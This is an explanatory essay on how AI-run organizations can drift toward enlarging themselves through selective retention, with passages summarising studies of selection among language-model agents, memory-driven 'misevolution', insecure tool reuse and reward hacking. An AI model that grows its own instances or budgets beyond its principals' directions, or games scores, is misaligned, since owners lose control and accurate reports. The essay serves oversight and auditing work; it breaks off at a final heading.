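# Self-favoring patterns in AI-run organizations: telling selection from bias in the models

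## What a self-favoring pattern is and how it can arise without bias

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or department in which AI models make most of the operating decisions that managers and staff would otherwise make. It may run many copies of one model at once, each called an instance. The organization acts on behalf of a principal, the person or body whose directions it should follow, such as an owner, board or ministry. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes firms that are becoming AI-run. They use AI agents that pursue goals and adapt to context, and algorithmic management, in which AI systems direct, evaluate and discipline the workforce.

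No principal gives directions on everything. A board may tell its organization to settle insurance claims within five days and under a certain cost, but it probably won't say whether to keep a second review team once a backlog clears, whether to renew a software license that two agents used last quarter, or how many instances to leave running overnight. These are unaddressed decisions, ones on which the principal gave no direction. The models make them anyway, usually by following a workflow, which is a reusable procedure together with its prompts, tools, stored notes and default settings. One workflow can determine hundreds of these decisions in a month, and the principal will see very few of them.

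A self-favoring pattern is a tendency, across many unaddressed decisions, toward outcomes that enlarge or protect the organization or its parts, such as keeping a review team, renewing a license or leaving instances running. A single decision can't establish the pattern, because keeping a review team is sometimes sensible. A high count of expansions can't establish it either, because an organization whose caseload has doubled should settle most staffing questions by growing. Identifying the pattern requires comparing the decisions with what an even-handed decision-maker, with the same facts and no stake in the outcome, would have done in the same cases. A workflow's lean is the share of unaddressed decisions it settles in the organization's favor, and a lean of 60% means little without an estimate of the even-handed figure.

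### A fair coin and a lopsided record

Suppose an organization faces 800 unaddressed decisions in a year, each a choice between expanding something and contracting it, and settles every one by tossing a fair coin. On average it gets 400 expansions and 400 contractions, which is the even-handed result. The expansions stand because nobody complains about them. Contractions cause friction, such as longer queues or subsystem errors, and some prompt a request for another look. Suppose half of the contractions, 200 of them, are reviewed once, and the organization tosses the coin again for each. On average, 100 of those become expansions. The record now holds 500 expansions and 300 contractions, so 62.5% of the standing decisions are expansions.

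Every toss was fair, and a complete log would show 500 expansions in 1,000 tosses. But an auditor who sees only the decisions in force sees 500 expansions and 300 contractions. That split is about seven standard deviations from even, which is too far to be luck. The auditor could correctly conclude that something skewed the record, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the coin was biased.

The tilt arises because the organization reviews only contractions. If half of the expansions also got a second toss, 100 decisions would flip in each direction and the record would stay at 400 and 400. The tilt grows with the share of contractions reviewed. Expansions' share of the standing decisions is 50% plus a quarter of the share of contractions that get a second toss, so reviewing every contraction would bring it to 75%. If half of the contractions came back for review after every toss, with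 no limit on the number of reviews, expansions would settle at two thirds of the record.

Suppose the coin is slightly loaded, so that it comes up "expand" 55% of the time, and half the contractions still get the one-sided review. The standing share rises to about 67%. Without the review, it would be 55%. So about 5 points of the departure from an even split come from the coin and about 12 from the review. The 55% figure corresponds to a real organization's neutral baseline, which is what would happen if workflows varied and the organization copied them, but their survival did not depend on their traits. An investigator can use the even-handed figure to check whether there is a pattern to explain, and the neutral baseline to estimate how much of that pattern would remain without selective keeping.

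### Three things people mean by bias

Most people who saw the 62.5% figure would call the organization biased. That word can describe three different situations, and an investigator has to distinguish them before choosing a remedy.

One possible cause of a self-favoring pattern is that the model prefers its own side. This preference is a disposition, meaning a tendency of the model itself that shows up across workflows and organizations. A model with this disposition will still find grounds to keep instances running if it is moved to another firm and given differently worded instructions. "Prefers" here means only that the model has a stable tendency in what it chooses, and implies nothing about inner experience.

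In another case, the workflow produces the pattern without any preference behind it. A renewal template might include the line "renew unless there is a documented reason to cancel", or a planning form might have a field for the resources a team needs next quarter but none for resources it could give back. An indifferent model that follows the renewal template competently will renew nearly everything, and so will a different model or a human clerk.

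Human firms work this way too. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Nelson (1982) give routines, the regular procedures a firm follows, a central place in their theory of business firms. Their chapter *Skills* uses the skilled individual as a guide to understanding the organization. A skilled performance involves many choices, but the performer makes most of them automatically, without noticing that there was a choice. A practiced typist, for example, does not decide on each letter of "through". Similarly, an agent halfway through a renewal workflow may never consider whether to keep a license, and if someone later asks why it did, it may not mention the default as a reason.

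The analogy is imperfect in a way that helps the investigator. Much of what a skilled person knows is tacit. The chapter's example, taken from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is swimmers who stay afloat by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, mostly without knowing it. A workflow's prompts and settings, however, are text that anyone with access can read. Reading them will catch obvious cases like the renewal template, but it may miss a self-favoring pattern that comes from many stored notes, or from two harmless-looking instructions that skew the outcome only in combination.

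The remaining situation is the coin-toss organization. Its model and decision procedure are both even-handed, and the record is skewed because of what the organization kept. Neither retraining the model nor rewriting the instructions for the toss would change that.

A real organization can have all three at once, so it helps to refer separately to the model's disposition, the workflow's slant, and the effect of what the organization retains, rather than calling them all "bias."

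### How copying makes a tilt grow

In one respect the coin-toss example is too mild. Its record tilts once and then stays at 62.5%, year after year, because nothing about one year's decisions carries over into the next. A pattern that grows without any change in the models needs workflows that pass on their traits. The process by which an organization keeps or copies some workflows, subsystems or instances more than others is organizational selection, and it can shift a trait such as lean under three conditions:

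1. **Variation.** Workflows differ in their lean.
2. **Inheritance.** A copy resembles its original in lean more closely than it resembles a workflow picked at random.
3. **Survival or copying that depends on the trait.** Workflows with a higher lean last longer, or leave more copies, than workflows with a lower one.

Suppose there are ten workflows, five with a lean of 40% and five with a lean of 60%, so the average is 50%. New teams start by copying an existing workflow, and they copy the high-lean ones twice as often because those have larger budgets and turn up more often when an agent searches for a template. If each generation of copies replaces the last, the average rises to 53.3% after one round, 56% after two and 57.8% after three, even though no workflow has changed and nobody has chosen growth. The average cannot pass 60%, the highest original lean, unless copying errors or deliberate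 edits produce a higher one.

The average lean stops shifting if any one of these conditions is missing. If all ten workflows had a lean of 50%, selection would have no differences to act on. If copies' leans were unrelated to their originals', the changes from one round would not carry over to the next. If every workflow were copied equally often, the average would stay where it began, as it does in the neutral baseline.

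The conditions come from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three similar principles and noted that they require a correlation between parent and offspring but no particular mechanism of inheritance. Cultural transmission therefore qualifies, and presumably so does duplicating a prompt file. The principles don't require scarcity either. Two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection can therefore occur even in an organization with money for every workflow, if some workflows multiply faster than others.

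Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited one, though he also offers two new formulations. Lewontin wrote that biologists had plenty of theory about selection among units other than individual organisms but almost no direct verification of it. Meeting the three conditions shows that selection can operate on a trait, but not how strong the effect is or whether something else moved the trait further.

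Economists had reached a similar idea earlier. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive by realizing profits, whatever reasoning or luck produced them. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Before long all the remaining traffic is on that road, and an onlooker might credit the drivers with foresight. Campbell (1975), in *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution*, applied to societies the formula of blind variation and selective retention, in which new forms arise without foresight and the environment keeps some of them. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, describe his 1965 chapter as one of the earliest and most influential applications of Darwinian theory to human culture. Winter and Nelson named Alchian among their antecedents, and their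 work added routines to the theory as what a firm keeps and passes on.

These authors had human firms and societies in mind. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that selection shifted the behavior of language-model agents in a simulated market, even though nobody had told the agents the payment rule.

In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every businessman says on a questionnaire that he has not adjusted his labor force. All of them may be telling the truth. Firms that happened to use less labor relative to capital now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average ratio of labor to capital falls even if no firm changes its own. Similarly, agents in an AI-run organization could accurately report that none of them favors growth while the organization drifts toward it, so their reports would not rule out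 such a drift.

The other example is a coin-matching game he took from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. Long survival is not evidence of merit or design until we know how many players started. For workflows, that means counting the ones the organization dropped, whose records are the most likely to be missing.

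Campbell thought that selection needs many units and a pressure that stays consistent for a long time, and he expected it to shape neighborhood laundries more readily than nations. An organization with thousands of workflows and a stable way of choosing among them fits these conditions better than one with six workflows and managers who rewrite the criteria every month. Harré adds that routines, unlike genes, sit inside governance structures that somebody designed. The rule that determines which routines survive may be a line in a configuration file, in which case the principal can change it.

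Alchian also cautioned that although the result does not require motive or foresight, he was not claiming that they are absent. Similarly, showing that selection could have produced a self-favoring pattern does not rule out a disposition in the models toward the same pattern.

### The order of work

Investigators therefore have to keep looking after they find a plausible explanation. The steps below are ordered so that each can use the results of the earlier ones.

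1. List what the organization keeps, copies and drops, including defaults that nobody thinks of as rules. In the coin-toss organization this step alone would uncover the one-sided review.
2. Judge whether selection could suffice. If workflows hardly differ in lean, or the organization has copied them only a few times, selection cannot account for a large shift and suspicion moves to the models or to the wording of the workflows.
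3. Calculate selection's share of the shift. The Price equation, which divides a change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes between originals and copies, serves for this.
4. Test the models apart from the workflows they inherited. A model that works from a template shaped by years of selective copying can look self-favoring when it is only following the template.
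5. Choose the remedy for the cause that the evidence supports: a change in what the organization keeps and copies, a rewritten workflow, a different or retrained model, or some combination of these.

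## Listing what the organization keeps, copies and drops

An organization's retention rule is whatever determines, by design or by default, what it keeps, copies or drops. Most organizations have a written version, such as a policy that every workflow must meet an accuracy target and pass a quarterly review. The rule in force may instead be a cleanup script that deletes anything that hasn't run for 30 days, or the order in which a search tool lists templates. The people who wrote the policy may not know that the script exists, so an investigator should infer the rule in force from what survived before reading the policy.

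Suppose an organization had 200 workflows in January and 134 of them still exist in July. The investigator sorts the January list by whether each workflow met the accuracy target and whether it had run in the past month.

| Workflow in January | Number | Still there in July | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, met the target | 90 | 86 | 96% |
| Busy, missed the target | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Idle, met the target | 60 | 15 | 25% |
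| Idle, missed the target | 20 | 5 | 25% |

Under the written policy, survival should have depended on accuracy, but 67% of the accurate workflows survived and so did 66% of the inaccurate ones. Survival was much more closely associated with activity, since 95% of the busy workflows survived, against 25% of the idle ones. The investigator still has to find the mechanism behind this association, for instance by checking in the deletion log whether the script removed the 60 missing idle workflows. The 20 idle workflows that survived are also worth checking. If 18 of them are called by other workflows, the organization has a second rule, which spares any workflow that another one depends on.

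A rule that favors busy workflows favors expansion only if workflows with a stronger lean toward expansion also run more often. That is plausible, since a second review team produces reports that other agents have to process. Lean would then be a correlated trait, spreading because it accompanies frequent use, which affects survival. To check this, the investigator has to measure lean among the deleted workflows as well as the surviving ones.

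### Intel's rule for factory capacity

The best-known case of a retention rule overtaking a stated strategy in a human-run company is that of the chipmaker Intel. Burgelman's *Strategy Is Destiny*, which draws on a twelve-year study inside Intel, distinguishes official corporate strategy (what top management states) from strategic action (what the company does). Resource allocation rules are part of what Burgelman calls the internal selection environment, where initiatives compete for money and attention.

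Intel's original business was DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chips that hold a computer's working data. It had long seen itself as "the DRAM company", as Burgelman (1991) notes in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*. Japanese manufacturers then learned to make interchangeable memory chips in large volumes, and margins fell. Intel also sold logic products based on the microprocessor, which it had first developed for a Japanese calculator company. These were niche products, but they earned more.

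In a podcast interview transcribed on Metacast, Burgelman explains the rule that connected Intel's memory and microprocessor businesses. Intel thought a company at the leading edge should earn high margins, so it told its factories to "maximize margin per wafer" (a wafer is the silicon disc from which chips are cut). Whenever capacity was short, the product with the highest margin got the additional capacity. Together, these routine production decisions moved the factories out of memory and into microprocessors while the company still described itself as a memory firm.

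The dates come from a graph that Andy Grove, who ran Intel, showed at a conference in 1989. Revenue from logic products passed revenue from memory in 1981, but top management did not act until 1985. Burgelman and Grove called the years between a period of "strategic dissonance". The graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because falling memory prices would have reduced memory's share of revenue even if the factories had changed nothing. Monthly figures for the capacity given to each product would be direct evidence.

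Research money did not follow the wafer rule. Burgelman says that memory kept as large a research budget as microprocessors, partly because Intel's best process engineers worked on it. According to the consultancy Innosight, memory had fallen to 4% of sales by the time of the decision but still took a third of research spending. (Burgelman's similar figure of 3 to 4% is for Intel's share of the memory market.) Intel therefore had at least two retention rules, and someone who looked only at research budgets would have concluded that it was still committed to memory. An investigator needs a separate list for each resource the organization allocates.

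Managers chose the wafer rule deliberately, but not in order to leave the memory business. *Paranoia Principle* (Fleschner, 2010) quotes Grove as saying that the strategies written by middle managers "had no bearing on anything we actually did", while the production planners "were already doing what the business required". On this account, the planners understood the shift they were carrying out.

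Top management still had to redirect the research money and announce the exit, and Grove recalled that Intel's managers "were at each other's throats" over it. Stanford GSB's *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* calls the capacity that top management needed "strategic recognition", which fits a decision to accept a change that had largely happened already. Grove's next step was more deliberate. He stopped licensing Intel's designs to rival manufacturers, which made Intel the only source of its next processor.

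Luck may also have played a part. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, a simulation study built on Burgelman's work, reports that his 1994 paper on the exit allowed for this. It also cites that paper's observation that Intel could at first convert its memory factories fairly easily. Had conversion been expensive, the same rule might have had little effect. The evidence also comes from a single firm, and Burgelman and Grove taught together, so their accounts are not independent. Burgelman's first paper on the case, *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation*, proposed more generally that internal experiments and selection are likely to precede a successful change of direction. The Intel case makes that credible but doesn't show how often it happens.

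Intel's drift did not enlarge the company at its owners' expense, and it probably saved them money. It is useful here because a rule about margin changed something the rule didn't cover. In an AI-run organization, a rule about usage or ratings could similarly change how self-favoring its workflows are.

### Choosing what to count

Intel also shows that the unit chosen before counting can determine whether selection is visible. The selection between 1980 and 1986 appears only when the unit is a product line. Someone who took the firm as the unit would have seen the same company in both years and no selection.

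In an AI-run organization, the unit of selection might be a prompt, a workflow, a stored memory, a tool, a team of agents or a model version. A good unit is one that the organization keeps or drops as a whole and whose copies resemble it. A team is a unit if managers set up new departments by cloning the entire team along with its notes. If they instead assemble each new team from a library of workflows, the units are the workflows rather than the team.

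A unit that is too large makes selection look like a change in behavior. Suppose a claims department has ten workflows, five with a lean of 40% and five with a lean of 60%. The cleanup script deletes three of the 40% workflows, which raises the department's average from 50% to 54.3%. An investigator who tracks departments sees the same department leaning further toward expansion and may suspect the model. The investigator has recorded a transmission change, meaning a change in lean between an original and its later version, even though no workflow changed.

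Using too small a unit creates false evidence. Suppose agents copy one 40-line template 30 times. Counting lines would give 1,200 successful copies, although the agents decided to copy at most 30 times. "Cite the policy number" would also appear as successful as "renew unless there is a documented reason to cancel", because all the lines in the template are copied together.

An organization may use only two or three model versions in a year, which is too few to reveal selection among them. Each replacement also changes every workflow's behavior on the same day, so it is better to treat it as a dated event and compare workflows only within the period when one version was running.

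Selection can operate at several levels at once, so tracking one kind of unit may not be enough. Harré points out that competition within a group may favor selfish strategies, while competition between groups often favors cooperative ones. For example, a workflow that holds more compute than it needs could spread inside its team even as teams full of such workflows lose budget to leaner teams. An investigator can handle this by recording the smallest thing that the organization copies or drops as a whole, along with its team, tool set and model version. The investigator can later add these small units into a departmental total, which would be impossible to split if nobody had recorded its parts.

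### How expansion leads to survival

Once the unit is settled, the investigator can look for ways that expanding something makes a workflow more likely to last or be copied. The most common may be a budget that follows usage. Suppose each team's compute budget for the next quarter is whatever it used in the last one plus 5%. Two teams start with 100 units and do the same work, but one always uses its whole budget and the other always leaves a tenth unused. After four quarters, the formula gives the first team about 122 units and the second about 80, though neither asked for growth.

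*Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* describes a related loop in large firms, in which resources help a business perform well and good performance then justifies giving it more. The budget ledger, the formula behind it and a measure of each team's workload would together reveal a usage-based rule. If budgets follow past spending more closely than they follow workload, the organization is rewarding spending.

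Copying can favor expansion even without a budget formula if agents choose templates by how successful they look. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of copying in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three language models write strategies for three games in which each player's interest conflicts with the group's. The prompts asked for either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, and each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game, 9,216 in all. They then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant defined by a model and an attitude. In every generation, each assistant played four games. Its user then compared results with a randomly chosen peer and sometimes adopted the peer's setup.

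The pressure to imitate was moderate. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1. With the standard formula at the study's setting, a user would copy a peer who scored 0.2 higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a peer with an equal score. Willis and colleagues simulated groups of 4 and groups of 64. In the larger groups, selfish setups came to dominate and the players' combined payoff ended up low.

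Group size matters in one of the games, where players can contribute one unit to a common pot that is doubled and divided equally among everyone. In a group of 4, a contributor gets half of the unit back, but in a group of 64 the return is only about 3%, so a player gains much more by keeping the unit. Users who copied setups that had earned a lot for their owners therefore spread a trait that left the group worse off. Willis and colleagues describe the analysis as structural rather than predictive, meaning that it identifies where such copying leads, not how long a real deployment would take to get there. The selfish setups were there from the start because the researchers had prompted for them.

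The design also shows how an investigator can miss inheritance by tracking the wrong unit. Users copied a peer's model and attitude but never the strategy itself, which Willis and colleagues assume is opaque even to the person using it. An investigator who searched for copied strategy files would have found none and might have ruled out inheritance. For templates in a real organization, the useful record is the log of template searches: what an agent looked for, which results it saw, their order and scores, and which one it copied.

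Deleting idle items is a cruder filter, and small differences in use can greatly affect which workflows survive. Suppose runs arrive at random and a monthly script deletes any workflow that has not run since the last check. A workflow that averages one run a month has less than a 1% chance of lasting the year. At three runs a month the chance is about 54%, and at ten survival is nearly certain. A procedure for closing down surplus teams may be valuable and still run only twice a year, while one that opens follow-up tasks generates more runs of its own. If managers also hesitate to interrupt busy workflows for review, those workflows gain a second advantage. The scheduler's deletion log, its inactivity threshold and the list of completed reviews would show both effects.

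Stored memories and skills need closer attention because they can change an agent's behavior while the model and its instructions stay the same. Researchers call agents that modify themselves through experience "self-evolving" and use "misevolution" for cases where the process goes wrong. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how misevolution happens through memory. The agent saves transcripts of runs that earned positive feedback, then retrieves those closest in meaning to a new task and uses them as a guide. Misevolution can also happen through tools, when an agent builds a flawed tool early on and keeps reusing it in sensitive tasks.

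That report compared the same models with and without the accumulated memory, counting the share of trials in which the agent's behavior triggered a safety risk. Holding the model constant separates what the memory store contributes from what the model does without it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied a broader set of changes, covering an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and found harmful outcomes even in agents built on top-tier models. These included weaker safety behavior, the creation and reuse of insecure tools, and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Changing the agents' prompts helped somewhat but came nowhere near fixing the problem. Both works studied safety failures, not growth in budgets or instances, so they support the mechanism without showing that it produces a self-favoring pattern.

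Selective memory can make an agent favor growth even when its model has no such preference. Suppose an even-handed agent receives 100 requests for extra instances and grants 50. The teams that made the requests rate the results according to what suits them, giving high marks to 80% of the grants and 20% of the refusals. The memory store keeps only the highly rated runs, so it holds 40 grants and 10 refusals. If the agent follows whichever precedent it retrieves, it will grant about 80 of the next 100 requests. After the same ratings, the store will hold 104 grants and 14 refusals, so 88% of the precedents will be grants. To detect this, an investigator needs each memory's score, the identity of whoever gave it, the memories retrieved for each decision, and the low-scoring runs that the system never stored.

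Large subsystems have a further advantage because other parts of the organization depend on them. Suppose the organization won't remove a subsystem while any workflow still calls it, and each calling workflow has a 50% chance of retiring in a given year. A subsystem with one caller then has a 50% chance of becoming removable by the end of the year, compared with about 3% for a subsystem with five. Some of those dependencies will be real needs that an even-handed manager would respect, while others will be leftovers, such as a workflow that requests a report and never uses it. A dated map of which workflows call which subsystems, and a record of refused removal requests, let the investigator distinguish real needs from leftovers and see whether the subsystem gained its callers before or after someone proposed removing it.

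Selection can also happen outside files and budgets. Agents may stop writing to colleagues who refuse their requests, so the inventory should include message logs. Where AI managers choose what to keep, it should also include the managers' instructions.

### The log an investigator needs

Most of these records exist somewhere in a typical organization, but in separate systems that use different names for the same workflow. What the investigator needs is a single log with one line for each item, including items that no longer exist. An extract might look like this:

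| Item | Copied from | Created | Outcome | Reason | Compute per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals A | Nothing | January 8 | Still in use | Busy, so no review | 40 hours |
| Renewals B | Renewals A | March 3 | Still in use | Billing depends on it | 65 hours |
| Renewals C | Renewals A, Vendor Check | March 3 | Deleted May 2 | 30 days without a run | 6 hours |

The second column lists each workflow's parents. Without it, the investigator can't tell whether a high-lean workflow inherited its lean or acquired it later through an edit. The column has to allow for several parents. Harré notes that institutional knowledge, unlike genes, also passes horizontally from one organization to another, and an agent can similarly combine pieces of two workflows from different teams. Dates let the investigator match changes in lean to changes in the rules or the model.

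The reason column should name the rule or person that caused the outcome, and the system that performs the deletion or copy should fill it in at the time. An explanation that an agent writes weeks later is much less useful, because it may omit the default or script that determined the outcome. The log should also record resource use, because that is often what triggers the rule.

The investigator has to estimate the lean of dropped items, which requires more than a name and a deletion date. The organization should therefore keep each deleted workflow's text and settings, along with a sample of its decisions.

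If nobody kept such a log, the investigator can rebuild part of it from backups, version histories and billing records. The least certain part will be which workflows were copied from which, since two may share wording because one is a copy of the other or because the same model wrote both. The list will also be missing the items that the organization dropped fastest. If an agent creates a workflow on the 3rd and a script deletes it on the 20th, a monthly backup will miss it.

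## Judging whether selection alone could produce the pattern

A log of what the organization kept and copied can show that selection took place. A short calculation can sometimes show whether selection was strong enough to cause the observed shift in lean.

Suppose the leans of an organization's workflows follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of them lie between 45% and 55%. Dropping the lower half and copying the upper half evenly to replace it raises the average by about 4 points. Most retention rules would raise it less, because they select on something like usage rather than on lean itself. If the correlation between usage and lean is 0.5, dropping the less-used half raises average lean by only about 2 points. If average lean jumped from 50% to 70% after one such round, most of the jump probably has another cause, perhaps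 a new model or an edit to a template that every workflow shares.

Several rounds can add up to a larger shift, but each one removes some of the differences that the next one needs.

### A market whose agents did not know the rules

The calculation assumes that AI agents respond to selection as other populations do. The most direct evidence that they can is the October 2026 experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, who built a market of 20 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. All 20 prompts were rewrites of one original, which told the agent that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit its answer with a tool. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

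Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One version of the market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer and allowed answers of any length. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit per token of output (a token is a word or part of a word). An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation" for the replacement.

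The agents could not have planned how to survive, because nobody told them how the market paid them, and they had no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. The instruction for rewriting prompts didn't mention accuracy, cost or profit either.

The average starting agent was losing money in both markets. With fines, an agent that was right 37% of the time lost about 215 units a round, and it needed 80% accuracy to break even. With token charges, an agent that wrote the starting average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round, and it had to write 100 tokens or fewer to break even. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of a neutral condition that had no payments and removed agents at random. The averages were as follows:

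| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original 20 prompts with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The prompts are readable. Late in the market with fines, they contained lines such as "Double-check your calculations". Late in the market with token charges, a prompt might include "You are a silent calculator".

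The change required little turnover. In the market with fines, an average of 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round, or fewer than 19 replacements per run for 20 places. So a short history of copying is a weak reason to rule out selection when the variants differ widely.

### Why accuracy collapsed

The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the intermediate steps, but those steps take tokens. A prompt that suppressed them made an agent cheaper to run but more often wrong. Low accuracy therefore spread along with low token use, even though nothing in the token market rewarded wrong answers.

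The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in the experiment and 0.78 among those in the neutral condition, so selection didn't create the link. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute it to the model. They chose a link researchers already knew about to demonstrate the effect, and they expect other links to be harder to anticipate.

A similar link could produce a self-favoring pattern. Suppose a workflow can grant a request for extra instances in one step but needs six to refuse it, because a refusal requires a reason, an alternative and a notice to the team. If the organization copies its fastest workflows, it will mostly copy the ones that grant requests, even if it selects only for speed. To check for this, the investigator should measure speed and lean among newly created workflows as well as established ones, because selection can distort the correlation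 among survivors. If speed, usage and ratings are all correlated, a regression on several traits can help separate their effects.

### What the neutral condition rules out

Pilgrim and colleagues used the neutral condition to find out what rewriting does without selection. Each round, the program removed two random agents and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. In an earlier study of cooperation among language-model agents, Vallinder and Hughes could not distinguish selection from a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies.

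Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, about as much as it fell in the token market. Pilgrim and colleagues report the rise as not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.039 before correction for the paper's 12 tests and 0.117 after. With only ten runs, this is weak evidence that there was no drift. They accept that Claude's rewrites may have favored more elaborate working, which would be a transmission change.

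If rewriting raises accuracy, the case for selection in the token market is stronger, because accuracy fell there anyway. The case is less clear in the market with fines. Final accuracy there was 94%, significantly higher than the 67% in the neutral runs, but about half of the 57-point rise might have happened without selection. Rewriting probably contributed less than that, because the neutral runs had about 48 replacements each and the runs with fines had fewer than 19. Token use in the market with fines ended only 60 tokens above the neutral figure, a difference that could be due to chance.

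In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final prompts descended from a single original. Random removal in the neutral condition also reduced the number of lineages, leaving fewer than 7 of the 20 originals with descendants. But turnover was almost identical in the two conditions, at 1.99 and 2 agents per round, so turnover can't explain why the token market kept so many fewer lineages. An investigator who finds that most workflows descend from one template should ask how much narrowing the same number of random deletions and copies would have caused.

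All the agents ran on one model and did one kind of arithmetic. They couldn't trade or communicate, and Pilgrim and colleagues had adjusted some of the settings in a pilot. More importantly for a self-favoring pattern, the agents had no budget to enlarge and made no decisions about growth. The experiment shows that selection can greatly change what AI agents do without the agents intending it. We don't yet know whether selection would change a self-favoring lean as readily.

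### Honest laboratories, worsening methods

Pilgrim's token market had no quality control. A model of scientific research by Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, does include a form of it, and runs for a million time steps. It contains 100 laboratories, and they never cheat. Each one has a level of effort, from 1 to 100, that represents how carefully it works. All start at 75. A time step goes like this:

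1. Each laboratory may begin a study. The chance is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort), so careful laboratories begin fewer.
2. It tests a hypothesis. Only 10% of new hypotheses are true. In the runs that let effort change, laboratories detect true ones 80% of the time, and their false-positive rate is 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × effort).
3. It publishes any positive result. Journals reject negative results on new hypotheses.
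4. One laboratory closes, usually an old one. The program then draws ten at random, and whichever has the highest total payoff from publishing founds a new laboratory. The newcomer inherits its founder's effort, occasionally with a small random change.

Under these formulas, a laboratory that puts in less effort publishes more. At an effort of 75, a laboratory has a 5% false-positive rate and publishes about 8 new findings per 100 time steps, of which 36% are false. At the minimum effort of 1, it has a 67% false-positive rate and publishes about 68 findings in the same time, of which 88% are false. In the simulation, effort fell and false findings increased, although no laboratory changed its methods in order to publish more.

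Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this in real research. They gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, in the social and behavioral sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and did not improve, despite decades of advice to raise it. These figures are consistent with selection, but they would look the same if researchers knowingly ran small studies to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath say the available evidence isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. An investigator faces the same difficulty with a self-favoring pattern.

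Laboratories in the model checked quality by replicating published findings. Journals accepted every replication, and each one earned half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed. It declined more slowly when Smaldino and McElreath fixed the share of replications at 25% or 50% of all studies, but it eventually fell to the minimum.

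One of the original results came from a coding error. In that simulation, laboratories were supposed to evolve their own replication rates, but the program kept using the starting rate of 1%. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, found the mistake after rebuilding the model from its written description. In the corrected version, replications climb to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 time steps and then decline. Effort falls throughout, at first because careless replications are an easy way to publish. The rebuilt model reproduced the other main results, including those with fixed replication rates.

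Such a heavy penalty failed because the model copied the best performer in a sample of laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath ran a simpler version without copying, in which half the laboratories worked at an effort of 75 and half at 15. With enough replication, the careful half could earn more on average. But the highest earners were careless laboratories that by luck had avoided a failed retest, and the copying rule would tend to pick those. Frequent audits in an AI-run organization therefore don't rule out selection for the behavior they penalize. The investigator should look at the workflows the organization copied, which may be quite different from the average workflow.

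The simulation can't show how common this is, because Smaldino and McElreath built in the trade-off between care and output and didn't test the full range of settings. An organization in which careful workflows are also the most productive would not face the same pressure.

### The same setups in small and large groups

The outcome of selection can also depend on the setting in which variants compete. In the imitation study by Willis and colleagues, selfish setups took over the groups of 64, but groups of 4 ended up quite differently, even though both started with the same choice of models and attitudes. The table gives the share of users with a "Collective" setup after 2,000 generations and the players' combined payoff, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

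| Game | Collective, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Collective, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups are more likely to contain only cooperative setups, and that these groups can earn so much that other users copy their members. Quadrupling the number of games per generation made little difference, while stronger imitation generally reduced the share of cooperative setups. Similarly, if an organization judges workflows by the results of a small team that shares its costs, restraint may spread where it would otherwise die out.

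The choice of model also mattered. In groups of 64, selfish setups running GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% of the population in the common-pot game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, given the same selfish instruction, wrote strategies that still cooperated often enough to keep payoffs high when everyone used them. Copying a successful setup can therefore mean copying a particular model's disposition, which would not appear in a log of the instructions alone.

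### Does selection favor selfish AI?

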